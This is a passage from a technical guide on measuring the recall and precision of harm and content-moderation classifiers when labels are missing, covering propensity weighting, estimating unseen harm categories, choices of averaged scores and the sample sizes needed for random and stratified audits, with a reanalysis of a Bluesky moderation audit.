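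In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) study systems such as film recommenders, which learn how users react only to the films they show. They prove that, even with unlimited data, the weighted estimate is wrong by exactly the expected reward from films that the recommender had no chance of showing. Capping the weights doesn't remove this error, because capping reduces random variation and the error is a bias. An evaluator could fill the gap with a model's predictions, but any errors in those predictions would then bias the estimate. *DOLCE* (2025), a later paper, concludes that some bias is unavoidable unless the gap is negligible or the predictions for it are good, and that both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

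### Zero propensity or bad luck

A category can also lack labels by chance. In the earlier example, 100 grooming messages each had a 2% chance of being labelled, and there was a 13% chance that none were. The records would then look the same as if the propensity were zero.

The difference becomes clear with more data. Among 1,000 grooming messages with the same 2% propensity, the evaluator should expect about 20 labels, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 500 million. If the propensity is zero, there will still be no labels. An evaluator who can't wait for more data has to check whether reviewers ever open such messages and whether their form has anywhere to record the harm. If the operator can describe the harm, another option is to plant test messages in the stream. If reviewers label none of 50 planted messages, the propensity is probably below 6%.

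Some real taxonomies have no category for a serious problem. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, including OpenAI's moderation categories. Of the 144 categories they could classify reliably, 104 describe a model's output, 25 describe the user's intent and 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child telling a chatbot that another person is hurting them. In one of their examples, a child asking for homework help mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The taxonomies mention child abuse only as something a model must not produce or a user must not ask for, so a reviewer who understood the child's message would have no label for it.

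A category can also have labels in one language and none in another. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. If a service took its labels from these datasets, the average labelling propensity for self-harm messages would be above zero, but the propensity for those in Hausa would be zero. Weighting would then count French messages more heavily to make up for the missing Hausa ones, although the classifier may perform much worse in Hausa.

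### Why the training data cannot fill the gap

Prakash, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels*, argue that some missing labels cannot be recovered from the training data by any method. They study web search, where clicks serve as labels and a page that the search engine never shows cannot get a click. For example, a page about genes is relevant to the query "what is an exon?", but a model can learn this from the data only if some click connects exons with genes. They call labels systematically missing when the data lacks every label that would convey a particular piece of knowledge.

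The argument rests on three postulates about the knowledge that people use to judge whether a page is relevant:

- **Externality:** the texts of the queries and pages do not reveal this knowledge.
- **Incompressibility:** no piece of knowledge follows from the others.
- **Sparsity:** each judgement depends on exactly one piece of knowledge.

If every query-page pair that depends on one piece of knowledge lacks a positive label, the labels of those pairs are all zero and carry no information about that knowledge. By sparsity, the labels of all other pairs depend on other pieces of knowledge, which carry no information about the missing one either. By externality, the texts carry none either. The true relevance of the affected pairs is therefore statistically independent of the training data and of any model trained on that data alone. This still holds if training uses propensity weighting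 or labels filled in by a second model trained on the same data.

A harm classifier might lack the information that dealers have started calling a drug "blue tickets". If no message containing the phrase has a label, nothing in the records shows that it refers to a drug.

A small unbiased test set will probably miss such harm as well. If one kind of harm makes up 0.1% of all harm, a random sample of 100 harmful messages has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. For a 90% chance of finding at least one example, auditors would need about 2,300 harmful messages, which in the running example means reading 2.3 million messages.

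Rare kinds of harm can add up to a large share of all harm. Suppose they make up 20%, and each is just common enough to get one label on average. By chance, about 37% of these kinds will get no label, so about 7% of all harm will be of a kind with no labelled example. Prakash and colleagues use the same calculation to derive a lower bound on this loss. Their proof applies whether labels are missing by chance or because the propensity is zero. But collecting data for longer helps only if the propensity is above zero. They warn that a search engine can keep collecting clicks without ever showing the pages it lacks information about.

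### Related harms share features

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the postulates do not fully hold in real applications. Incompressibility is the most doubtful for harm, because a classifier that learns to recognise one kind of threat also learns something about others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a small guard model with and without the examples from four randomly chosen harm topics, then tested both versions on those topics.

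| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100% |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

Removing examples of the first three topics from the training data hardly affected the model's performance on them. Disinformation was an easy case because the training data still included a closely related topic, harm caused by misinformation. Copyright violations have less in common with the other topics, and recall for them fell from about 77% to 45%, assuming 100% precision within the topic. Precision should be 100% because only unsafe prompts have a topic in this dataset.

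A moderation service would probably get somewhat worse results. The researchers deleted the examples of the four topics from the training data, but a service would usually keep its unlabelled harmful messages there as harmless examples, which trains the classifier to classify similar messages as harmless.

The other two postulates are also doubtful for some harms. Externality is plausible for coded drug slang but not for an explicit death threat, which can be identified from its wording alone. Sparsity is doubtful for grooming, because a reviewer may need to know both people's ages and what they said earlier.

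Shared features can help a classifier catch unlabelled harm, but an evaluator can't tell from them how much it caught. The researchers could measure the drop for copyright only because their test set had labels for that category.

### Adding outside knowledge with language models

Prakash and colleagues propose SKIM, which takes the missing knowledge from language models and the text of web pages. GPT-4 wrote sample queries for tens of thousands of pages, and the researchers used those queries to train a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The smaller model then wrote queries that each page in the dataset could answer. SKIM matches these generated queries to similar queries from real users and adds the resulting query-page pairs to the training data as positive examples.

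The researchers tested this with two existing classifiers, Renée and DEXML, on two datasets. The first dataset matches Bing queries to about 800,000 web pages, with clicks as training labels and human judgements as test labels. The second dataset matches Wikipedia titles to about two million categories. To simulate biased labelling in the Wikipedia dataset, they kept a training label only if another model ranked the category among its top 200 for that title, but they tested on the complete labels. The table shows recall among each classifier's top 100 predictions.

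| Classifier and training method | Bing, human labels | Wikipedia, simulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Renée | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Renée with propensity weighting | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Renée with SKIM | 52.4% | 28.3% |
| DEXML | 39.1% | 15.3% |
| DEXML with propensity weighting | 39.4% | 15.9% |
| DEXML with SKIM | 49.6% | 25.4% |

SKIM raised recall by at least 10 points in all four comparisons, while weighting had little effect on recall or lowered it in three of them. The human-labelled test has only 88 queries, so differences of a few points on it could be due to chance.

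The weights in this test came from the frequency-based formula, so better propensities might have improved the results. Prakash and colleagues checked this in another simulation on the Wikipedia data, where they knew the true propensities. Weighting with them raised Renée's recall by about 2 points, compared with about 13 for SKIM. Categories outside the top 200 had no chance of a label, so correctly weighting the remaining labels could not make up for the missing ones.

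Random selection worked better still. When the researchers trained Renée on a random 2.8% of all true title-category pairs, recall was about 37%, compared with about 12% when they trained it on the same number of pairs chosen with the simulated bias.

On a test set with the same missing labels as the training data, the DEXML models had a recall of about 43% with the methods that used no outside knowledge and 37.6% with SKIM. An engineer who relied on that test would have rejected SKIM, even though it was the best method.

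SKIM would be harder to apply to harm because it starts from a complete list of pages. The equivalent for a harm classifier is a list of harm categories, and a language model can write examples only for the categories on it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model trained on synthetic data, notes that the data's coverage depends on how detailed the taxonomy is. Synthetic examples could help with self-harm in Hausa, which is easy to name, but not with a harm nobody has thought of. They also can't show how common a harm is, because the operator decides how many to generate.

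### Bounds on overall recall

An evaluator can still calculate the range in which overall recall must lie. Let u be the share of all harm that falls in unlabelled categories, r the recall in the other categories and s the unknown recall in the unlabelled ones. Then

overall recall = (1 − u)·r + u·s

Since s must be between 0 and 1, overall recall lies between (1 − u)·r and (1 − u)·r + u. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, that is 72% to 92%. The range is always u wide, so labelling more examples in the known categories gives a more precise estimate of r but does not narrow the range. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same algebra to split a model's accuracy between situations with enough data and situations without.

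The number of flagged messages can narrow the range of possible overall recall. In the running example, 250 harmful messages outside the taxonomy make up 20% of the new total of 1,250. With 60% recall in the known categories, overall recall lies between 48% and 68%. But the classifier flagged only 800 messages, and 600 of those are harmful messages in the known categories. Even if the other 200 were all harmful, overall recall would be 800/1,250, or 64%.

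Those 200 messages count as false positives because they fit none of the service's categories. Reviewers could reread them and look for any kind of harm. If they found 50 harmful messages, precision would rise from 75% to 81%, and overall recall would be 650/1,250, or 52%. The evaluator can measure s this way with little extra work, but still has to know how much harm lies outside the taxonomy.

### Estimating the harm in unseen categories

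Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the probability of something not yet seen while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

share of harm in unseen categories ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of harmful items in a random sample and f₁ is the number of categories that occur exactly once in it. Suppose auditors find 500 harmful items and sort them into categories, 15 of which have only one item. The chance that the next harmful item belongs to an unseen category is then about 15/500, or 3%.

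To see why this works, imagine setting aside each of the 500 items in turn. Exactly 15 of them belong to a category that doesn't occur among the other 499. If the items are a random sample, the next one should belong to a new category about as often, or about 3% of the time.

With u = 0.03 and r = 0.9, overall recall lies between 87.3% and 90.3%. Here, u covers only categories that are absent from the sample. Auditors can directly count any harms that are in the sample but not in the service's taxonomy.

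The estimate can be quite uncertain. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers a question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. If one more meaning had occurred once, the estimate would be 27%, and with one fewer it would be 13%. A sample of 500 gives a more stable estimate, but if 15 categories occur once, random variation still gives a range of roughly 2% to 5%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n, or a root-mean-square error of about 3.5 percentage points for 500 items.

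For a safety decision, an upper limit is more useful than a best guess. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the idea to failures that testers of AI agents have not yet seen. A standard upper limit, which holds whatever the true frequencies of the categories, is

f₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 15 single categories among 500 items and δ = 0.05, the limit is 26%, so overall recall could be anywhere from 67% to 93%. This limit also assumes that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. Li and colleagues derive one that remains valid if the tester checks it after every item and stops once it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than the standard limit.

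The estimate also depends on how finely auditors divide the categories. When Pal and colleagues divided about 1,500 recordings of physical activity into 44 and then 78 states instead of 14, the share of activity in states with too few examples rose. Similarly, if auditors sorted 500 harmful items using Stepanov and Smechov's taxonomy, few of its 16 broad categories would probably have exactly one example, but many of its 854 narrow ones would. Li and colleagues suggest counting an AI failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. By that rule, a moderation service would count a new kind of scam as a separate category only if it needed a new policy or detector.

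### What the estimate requires

The harmful items must come from a random sample of the whole stream. If they come from user reports, 3% is the chance that the next reported harm is new, and the estimate leaves out harms that nobody reports. At one harmful message per thousand, auditors would have to read about 500,000 random messages to find 500 harmful ones. Li and colleagues extend their method to samples that over-represent some inputs, as long as the tester knows how the sampling differs from real use. Even a perfect sample describes only the period it came from, so auditors can't use it to estimate the chance that a new harm will appear next month.

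Reviewers must also be able to recognise harm that is not on their list. If they force 10 of the 15 unusual items into familiar categories, the estimate drops from 3% to 1%, although the harm has not changed. If they mark an unfamiliar harm as harmless, it disappears from the sample.

Language models have sometimes forced unsafe items into a listed category when none fits. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the categories from several harm taxonomies and asked models whether unsafe items fitted any that remained. On the categories of *Aegis2.0*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 32% and GPT-4o-mini had 36%, because both tended to make this mistake. The paper's own model, ProGuard-7B, which was trained for this task, reached 64%. More recent models may do better, but an operator who uses one as a reviewer should first remove some categories and test whether the model recognises that items from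 them no longer fit.

Human reviewers may make the same mistake if their form offers only a fixed list of categories. It would be safer to ask them first whether a message is harmful, then have them describe the harm in their own words, and leave sorting into categories for later. If reviewers had to choose from 13 categories and used each at least twice, f₁ would be zero no matter how much harm fell outside the list.

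## Rare categories and the choice of average

Most readers want one number, so an evaluator with good counts for every category still has to decide how to combine them. For a service with many insults and little grooming, this choice can change the reported recall from 87% to 23% for the same classifier decisions.

### Missing labels and rare labels

Schultheis and colleagues conclude that missing labels and rare labels are "rather orthogonal problems" that need different tools. Missing labels make a score hard to estimate. But even if every label were present and correct, evaluators would still have to choose which score to use, because they must decide how much a category with twelve messages should count relative to one with ten thousand.

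Each problem can occur without the other. In the earlier example with 12 bomb threats and 10,000 rude remarks, suppose the service labels all 12 threats instead of 10. Every score for threats is then correct, but a classifier that misses all of them loses only 0.12 points of pooled recall. If the 1,000 labelled rude remarks are a random sample, they are plenty for measuring recall on rude remarks, but nine out of ten correct flags in that category count as false alarms.

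The problems of rarity and missing labels became hard to separate because the frequency formula of Jain, Prabhu and Varma gives rare labels low propensities and therefore high weights. They thought this justified existing rules of thumb that boost rare items, and later papers cited propensity-weighted precision as evidence of good performance on rare labels. Wei and colleagues list rarity and missing labels as separate challenges, but include the propensity-weighted loss among the remedies for rarity.

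Schultheis and colleagues object that if the weights correct for missing labels, weighted precision is just a better estimate of ordinary precision, so it makes no sense to trade one off against the other. A trade-off makes sense only if the weights represent importance, and in that case there is no reason to base them on propensities.

Propensity-weighted precision is also a weak measure of performance on rare labels. In *Generalized test utilities for long-tail performance in extreme multi-label classification*, Schultheis, Kotłowski and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier on all of the roughly 13,000 categories in AmazonCat and another on only the 1,000 most common, which left it unable to predict nine in ten of the categories. They tested both on the full set. Over the top five predictions, ordinary precision fell from 63.7% with the first classifier to 58.2% with the second, and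 propensity-weighted precision fell from 70.4% to 57.4%, while recall averaged over categories fell from 30.6% to 4.1%.

### Six scores for the same two categories

In the earlier example, the classifier catches 855 of 900 explicit insults (category A) and 10 of 100 grooming messages (category B). To calculate F1, suppose it flags 1,000 messages as insults and 20 as grooming.

| Score | Definition | Value |
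|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | Caught messages divided by all harmful messages | 865 / 1,000 = 86.5% |
| Category-averaged recall | Mean of the categories' recalls | (95% + 10%) / 2 = 52.5% |
| Category-averaged F1 | Mean of the categories' F1 scores | (0.90 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.53 |
| Worst-category recall | Lowest recall of any category | 10% |
| Coverage | Share of categories with at least one correct detection | 2 / 2 = 100% |
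| Severity-weighted recall | Severity of the caught harm divided by severity of all harm | 1,355 / 5,900 = 23.0% |

The last row counts each grooming message as equal in harm to 50 insults, so the classifier catches 855 + 50 × 10 = 1,355 units of harm out of 900 + 50 × 100 = 5,900. Pooled F1 would be 0.86. A paper's definition of averaged F1 also matters, because the harmonic mean of averaged precision and averaged recall is 0.59 here instead of 0.53.

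Category-averaged recall also contains an implicit severity weight. Since there are nine times as many insults as grooming messages, weighting the two categories equally makes each grooming message count as much as nine insults. If the number of insults doubled next month, each grooming message would count as much as eighteen, even though grooming would be no worse than before. An explicit severity weight has the advantage of staying fixed until the operator changes it.

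The choice of average matters most when engineers decide what to work on. Catching the remaining 45 insults would raise pooled recall by 4.5 points but severity-weighted recall by less than one point. Raising recall for grooming from 10% to 90% would add only 8 points to pooled recall but 68 to severity-weighted recall.

One weight per category is still crude, because severity varies within a category. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of severity for each of 11 harmful topics. For privacy invasion, a general discussion is at level 1 and directly usable instructions are at level 4. These levels rank responses, but the operator must still decide how many level-1 responses are as bad as one at level 4. The operator can't rely on the classifier's own score for this, since the researchers found that a moderation model's predicted probability of "unsafe" is only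 weakly related to severity.

### Severity weights and propensity weights

In the example, a grooming message has a severity of 50. Its labelling propensity is 2%, so its inverse propensity is also 50. A single factor of 50 cannot account for both severity and missing labels. The table shows the results of applying each set of weights to the labelled messages, using the average numbers of labels (450 insults, of which the classifier caught 427.5, and two grooming messages, of which it caught 0.2).

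| Weights | One labelled insult counts as | One labelled grooming message counts as | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 94.6% |
| Inverse propensity | 2 | 50 | 86.5% |
| Severity | 1 | 50 | 79.5% |
| Both, multiplied | 2 | 2,500 | 23.0% |

Inverse propensities alone recover true pooled recall, and the product recovers true severity-weighted recall. Severity alone gives 79.5%, which is neither.

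The two weights also change for different reasons. If reviewers began to label every message, all the inverse propensities would fall to 1, but grooming would be as severe as before. A more severe category can even have a smaller inverse propensity. A service that labels 10 of 12 bomb threats and a tenth of all rude remarks has inverse propensities of 1.2 and 10, so an evaluator who used these as measures of importance would give one rude remark more weight than eight bomb threats.

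Schultheis and colleagues suggested the multiplied version in 2022, noting that even work that trained with both kinds of weight did not evaluate with both. Its drawback is that the estimate is unstable. Estimated severity-weighted recall is 95% if no grooming message is labelled, 25% if one missed by the classifier is labelled, and 14% if two are.

### Choosing decisions to suit the score

An operator can also use these scores to choose what the classifier flags. In a 2023 paper, Schultheis and colleagues consider a system that must give each item in a fixed batch exactly k labels. A trained model supplies the probability that each label applies, and the system looks for the labels with the highest expected score on that batch. The score can be any sum over categories in which each term depends on that category's true positives, flags and actual positives. Schultheis and colleagues call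 such scores generalised test utilities.

For some metrics, the system can choose labels for each item separately. To maximise ordinary precision, it picks the k most probable labels. To maximise category-averaged recall, it first divides each label's probability by the expected number of positives in that category, which favours rare labels.

This doesn't work for averaged F1 or coverage, because the value of one more flag depends on what the system has flagged elsewhere. Suppose a batch should contain two grooming messages on average, and one message has a 30% chance of being grooming. Using expected counts,

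F1 ≈ 2 × expected true positives / (flags + expected positives)

If the system has not flagged anything else as grooming, flagging this message raises F1 from 0 to 0.6/3 = 0.20. If it has already flagged two messages with an 85% chance each, F1 is 3.4/4 = 0.85, and flagging this one lowers it to 4/5 = 0.80. The right decision therefore depends on what else the system has flagged, even though the message and its probability are the same. This dependence is stronger for coverage, because after one certain detection in a category, further detections there add nothing.

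The proposed algorithm starts with random labels and goes through the items one at a time. For each item, it keeps the other items' labels fixed and picks the k labels that add most to the score. It repeats this until the gains become negligible, usually after a few passes, but it may reach only a local optimum.

The table shows results on AmazonCat with five labels per item. Every row uses probabilities from the same trained model, and only the rule for choosing labels differs.

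| Score that the decisions maximise | Precision | Averaged recall | Averaged F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 68.0% | 31.3% | 29.3% | 52.6% |
| Propensity-weighted precision | 66.6% | 45.0% | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Averaged recall | 38.9% | 65.5% | 30.4% | 82.9% |
| Averaged F1 | 60.7% | 52.3% | 49.5% | 79.6% |
| Coverage | 3.2% | 39.1% | 14.2% | 84.4% |

Maximising averaged F1 raised it by 20 points and lowered precision by seven, a trade-off many operators would accept. The trade-off was worse on Wikipedia-500K, where averaged F1 rose by eight points and precision fell by ten. The paper suggests maximising a mixture of the two scores. Coverage is a dangerous target on its own, since the system with the best coverage got 97% of its predictions wrong.

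The method fits recommendations better than moderation. Most messages need no harm label, so assigning a fixed number of labels to each message makes little sense. A user who appeals against a removal would also be surprised that the decision depended on other people's posts. The experiments score predictions against the recorded labels, so the method changes which score the system maximises but does not correct for missing labels.

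### Categories with two labelled examples, or none

With two labelled positives, measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and its standard deviation is 35 points if true recall is 50%. Averaging reduces this noise only if there are many categories. For 20 such categories, the average has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and for the 854 narrow categories in Stepanov and Smechov's taxonomy it would be about 1.2. Researchers with thousands of categories can therefore use averages that would be too noisy for a typical harm taxonomy, which has a few dozen at most.

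Worst-category recall has a more serious problem, because the category with the lowest measured recall may be lowest only by chance. If 20 categories each have two labelled positives and a true recall of 50%, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will show a recall of zero. If true recall is 80% in every category, the chance is still 56%.

Some categories will have no labelled positives, so their recall is undefined (0/0). If the number of labelled positives per category varies randomly around an average of two, about 13.5% of categories will have none. With a true recall of 50% in every category, the average recall will be about 50% if the evaluator leaves out the empty categories, 43% if they count as 0%, and 57% if they count as 100%. Papers often don't state which convention they use, although the choice alone can change the average by 14 points.

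Leaving empty categories out of the average seems the most reasonable option, but it favours operators with poor labelling. The less often reviewers label a kind of harm, the more likely its category is to be empty and left out. If no grooming message has a label, for example, averaged recall is 95% instead of 52.5%.

F1 is undefined in an empty category if the classifier flags nothing, but a single false alarm makes it zero. If undefined scores count as 100%, one wrong flag among a million messages can lower the average F1 over 20 categories by five percentage points.

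It is safer to report the number of labelled positives for each category, name the empty ones and give the average as a range. Here the range would be 43% to 57%, since the recall of an empty category could be anything from 0% to 100%. Merging similar categories also helps, provided the operator would treat them the same way.

### Reporting in recent papers

Many papers on harm classifiers lead with one pooled score. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard model called LR-Guard and mainly reports F1 pooled across all kinds of unsafe prompts. An appendix gives F1 for 14 categories but not the number of prompts in each. LR-Guard beats the model it learned from in three categories, loses in two and ties in nine.

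The missing numbers can be estimated. If every prompt in a category is unsafe, precision is 100% and F1 depends only on how many prompts the model caught. On sensitive information about organisations, the scores of 92.5% and 90.1% fit 43 and 41 prompts caught out of 50. By the same reasoning, all five differences come to one or two prompts each, in categories of 38 to 50 prompts, so they are no evidence that either model is better at detecting any kind of harm.

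*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* reports both pooled and averaged scores. Qwen3Guard-8B, an existing guard model, had an F1 of 80.2% for telling safe from unsafe content, but for naming the right categories its pooled F1 was 37.5% and its averaged F1 was 26.6%. Training on the benchmark raised the three scores to 91.3%, 71.8% and 70.5%, so much of the original gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with the taxonomy. The category scores leave out all safe items, so false alarms on harmless messages don't affect them.

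Averaged F1 gives rare threats equal weight, but it is not very reliable, although the paper calls it "a reliable proxy for tracking performance on rare, critical threats". Only 70 items in the whole dataset belong to child abuse alone. A test set with a fifth of the data would contain about 14 of them, plus some that also belong to other categories. One more correct detection in a category of 14 can raise the average over 15 categories by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is about the size of the paper's own system's lead over the best competing model (0.45 points).

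The paper also tests on two held-out datasets of chatbot prompts and general text. The formula always divides by 15, and the paper gives no rule for empty categories. If the held-out datasets contain no examples of "agent safety" (AI agents taking unauthorised actions) and that category counts as zero, a perfect classifier would score only 93%.

An average can also give harmless content very little weight. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) averages F1 over 42 outcomes, including "no rules broken", on 3,302 sentences. The F1 for "no rules broken" therefore makes up only 1/42 of the average, however many of the sentences are harmless.

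Scores for individual categories are more informative than any average. *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists F1 for each of 27 rules derived from the EU AI Act. Llama Guard 2 averages 0.48, but its scores range from 0.05 to 0.82. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, publishes how often each label occurs, which readers need to judge the uncertainty. In its test set, 81% of the unsafe items break at least two rules, so if the labels are merged into a single "unsafe" verdict, a classifier often gets full credit for detecting only one violation.

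Worst-category recall can reveal damage that an average understates. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that classifies a post by finding similar past cases and taking a vote among their labels. They varied the balance of labels in the library of past cases while keeping its size fixed. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common, averaged F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, while recall on the worst label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

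One of their test sets has 1,000 items in each of five categories, enough to measure recall for each to within about three points. Few operators could get that many per category from a random sample of their own traffic.

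## Random and stratified audits of unflagged content

A random audit of unflagged messages measures missed harm without requiring a guess about how likely each message was to be labelled. However, reviewers have to read many messages to find a few harmful ones, because nearly all unflagged messages are harmless.

### Why recall needs unflagged messages

Precision depends only on flagged messages, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. In the running example, reviewing 200 of the 800 flagged messages gives precision to within about five percentage points. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) describes estimating precision as statistically simple but hard for the reviewers, because many wrongly flagged posts are borderline cases.

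Recall also depends on how many harmful messages the classifier missed. The auditor has to estimate that number by drawing another sample from the 999,200 unflagged messages and multiplying the share of the sample that is harmful by 999,200.

An error in the number missed carries over to recall (r) roughly as follows:

error in recall ≈ r · (1 − r) · (relative error in the number missed)

If the estimate of missed harm is within 20% of the truth, estimated recall is within about five points of true recall when true recall is 60%, and within about one point when it is 95%. The count of misses can therefore be less exact when recall is high. But a classifier with high recall also leaves fewer misses to find, so auditors have to label more unflagged content to reach the same relative error.

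### How many labels a random sample needs

Let p be the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, and n the number the reviewers read. The standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. To get within 20% of p, the auditor needs

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2p

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96/0.2)² · (1 − p)/p ≈ 96 · (1 − p)/p

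The table converts this into working time, based on the annotator in Wei, Zufall and Jia's study, who labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. Labelling long chatbot conversations would take more time.

| Share of harmful messages | Labels needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 2,200 | 4 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 16 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 96,000 | 160 |
| 0.04% (unflagged messages in the running example) | 240,000 | 400 |
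| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 960,000 | 1,600 |

In every row, the reviewers find roughly 96 harmful messages. The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number, and the reviewers read the other messages only to find the harmful ones. Halving the margin of error to 10% requires finding four times as many harmful messages, about 384.

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the stream. In the running example, a sample of 240,000 would be almost a quarter of the unflagged messages, and correcting for this lowers the required sample to about 193,000. That is still far more messages than most operators would pay to label for one estimate of recall.

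### When reviewers find nothing

When harm is rare, a small audit will often find none. The estimated share is then zero, and so is its standard error by the formula above, which makes the result look perfectly precise. A better summary is the 95% upper limit on the harmful share, which is about 3/n when n random messages contain no harm (the rule of three).

The rule estimates the largest harmful fraction, p, for which a clean sample is still plausible. The chance that n randomly sampled messages are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

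Suppose the auditor reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages in the running example. The classifier missed 400 harmful messages, but there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none of them. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged messages is 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 missed messages. Since the classifier caught 600 harmful messages, recall could be anything from 17% to 100%. To show that recall is above 90%, the auditor would need to read about 45,000 unflagged messages and find none harmful.

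### The Bluesky audit

In their study of Bluesky's moderation service, Singh and colleagues estimated precision from 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and recall from 1,000 random posts. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers considered 83.7% of the labelled posts they sampled harmful, whether or not they agreed with the label. But they sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels, and the service uses some of those labels far more than others.

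| Label | Share of all labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 70.9% | 100% |
| Sexual | 21.6% | 85.6% |
| Nudity | 2.6% | 93.7% |
| Rude | 2.1% | 50.9% |
| Sexual art ("sexual-figurative") | 1.3% | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | 0.9% | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| Threat | 0.1% | 89.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.1% | 91.9% |

The published 83.7% is therefore close to an average of the precision in each category, in which "rude" counts as much as "porn". Weighting each label by how often the service applied it gives a precision of about 95%, and the true value is probably between 93% and 97% after allowing for sampling error. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two most common labels, because even 111 correct "porn" labels out of 111 are consistent with an error rate of almost 3%.

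The researchers judged 27 of the random posts harmful, and the service had labelled six of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval about 11% to 41%). The narrower range given earlier assumed that about ten of the random posts had labels. The service had caught six of the ten posts with harms that it mostly labels automatically, such as sexual images. It had caught none of the 17 with harms, such as insults and threats, that it leaves mainly to people. By the rule of three, recall for that group is probably below 18%. Singh and colleagues explain that moderators usually read only posts that somebody has reported or the system has flagged.

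The audit contains enough information for a better estimate of overall recall. Only six of the 1,000 random posts had labels, fewer than the service's overall labelling rate would predict, which lowered measured recall by bad luck. The auditor can avoid this by using the sample only for the unlabelled posts:

- **Caught:** 11.9 million labelled posts at 95% precision give about 11.3 million harmful ones.
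- **Missed:** 21 of the 994 unlabelled posts were harmful, which scales up to about 23.8 million among the 1.13 billion posts without a label.

Recall is then 11.3 / (11.3 + 23.8), or 32%, with a range of roughly 24% to 43%. The service still misses most harmful posts, but by this estimate there are about three in total for each one it catches, rather than four and a half.

These estimates take the researchers' judgements as correct, although they read replies without the rest of the conversation.

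### Why a search for similar posts cannot give recall

Singh and colleagues also looked for missed harm more directly, by taking 336 labelled posts with a single image and finding the most similar unlabelled post to each in a collection of 40 million. They ran these matches through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automated system, built from its published rules and the commercial image classifier it uses. The reconstruction flagged 47. The researchers read the other 289 and judged 36 of them harmful.

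This was an efficient way to find errors and identify causes that an engineer could act on. In 22 of the 36 cases, the image classifier gave a relevant score below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, the only high scores were for features that the rules don't use, such as suggestive poses.

The paper is wrong to treat the 36 posts, 10.7% of the lookalikes, as a lower bound on the loss of recall for automated labels. Recall depends on the share of harmful posts that the service missed, whereas 10.7% is the share of selected posts that were harmful and missed. The selection also favoured harmful posts. In the random sample, only four of 994 unlabelled posts (0.4%) contained harm of the kinds that Bluesky labels automatically.

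Reweighting the search results cannot produce a recall figure either, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a given missed post. Harm that resembles nothing the service has labelled had practically no chance of being found. The search also started only from automatically labelled images, so it left out the insults and threats that made up most of the missed harm in the random sample.

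### Dividing the stream by score

An auditor can use the classifier's scores to save labels without losing the ability to estimate recall. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the stream into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If group h has N_h messages and a share p̂_h of its sample is harmful, then

estimated number of harmful messages = sum of N_h · p̂_h over all groups

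The auditor can read a larger share of the high-scoring group because each result is used only in the estimate for its own group. This is inverse-propensity weighting with inclusion probabilities set by the auditor. The auditor can also set a separate probability for each message.

In the running example, suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring messages contain 700 of the 1,000 harmful ones, including the 600 that the classifier flagged. The other 990,000 messages contain 300. The auditor can afford 10,000 labels and reads 1,000 messages from the high-scoring group and 9,000 from the rest. The variance of the estimated total is the sum of the two groups' variances, each close to N_h² · p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, where n_h is the number reviewed:

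- **High-scoring group:** about 5,900, allowing for the fact that reviewers read a tenth of it
- **Low-scoring group:** about 33,000

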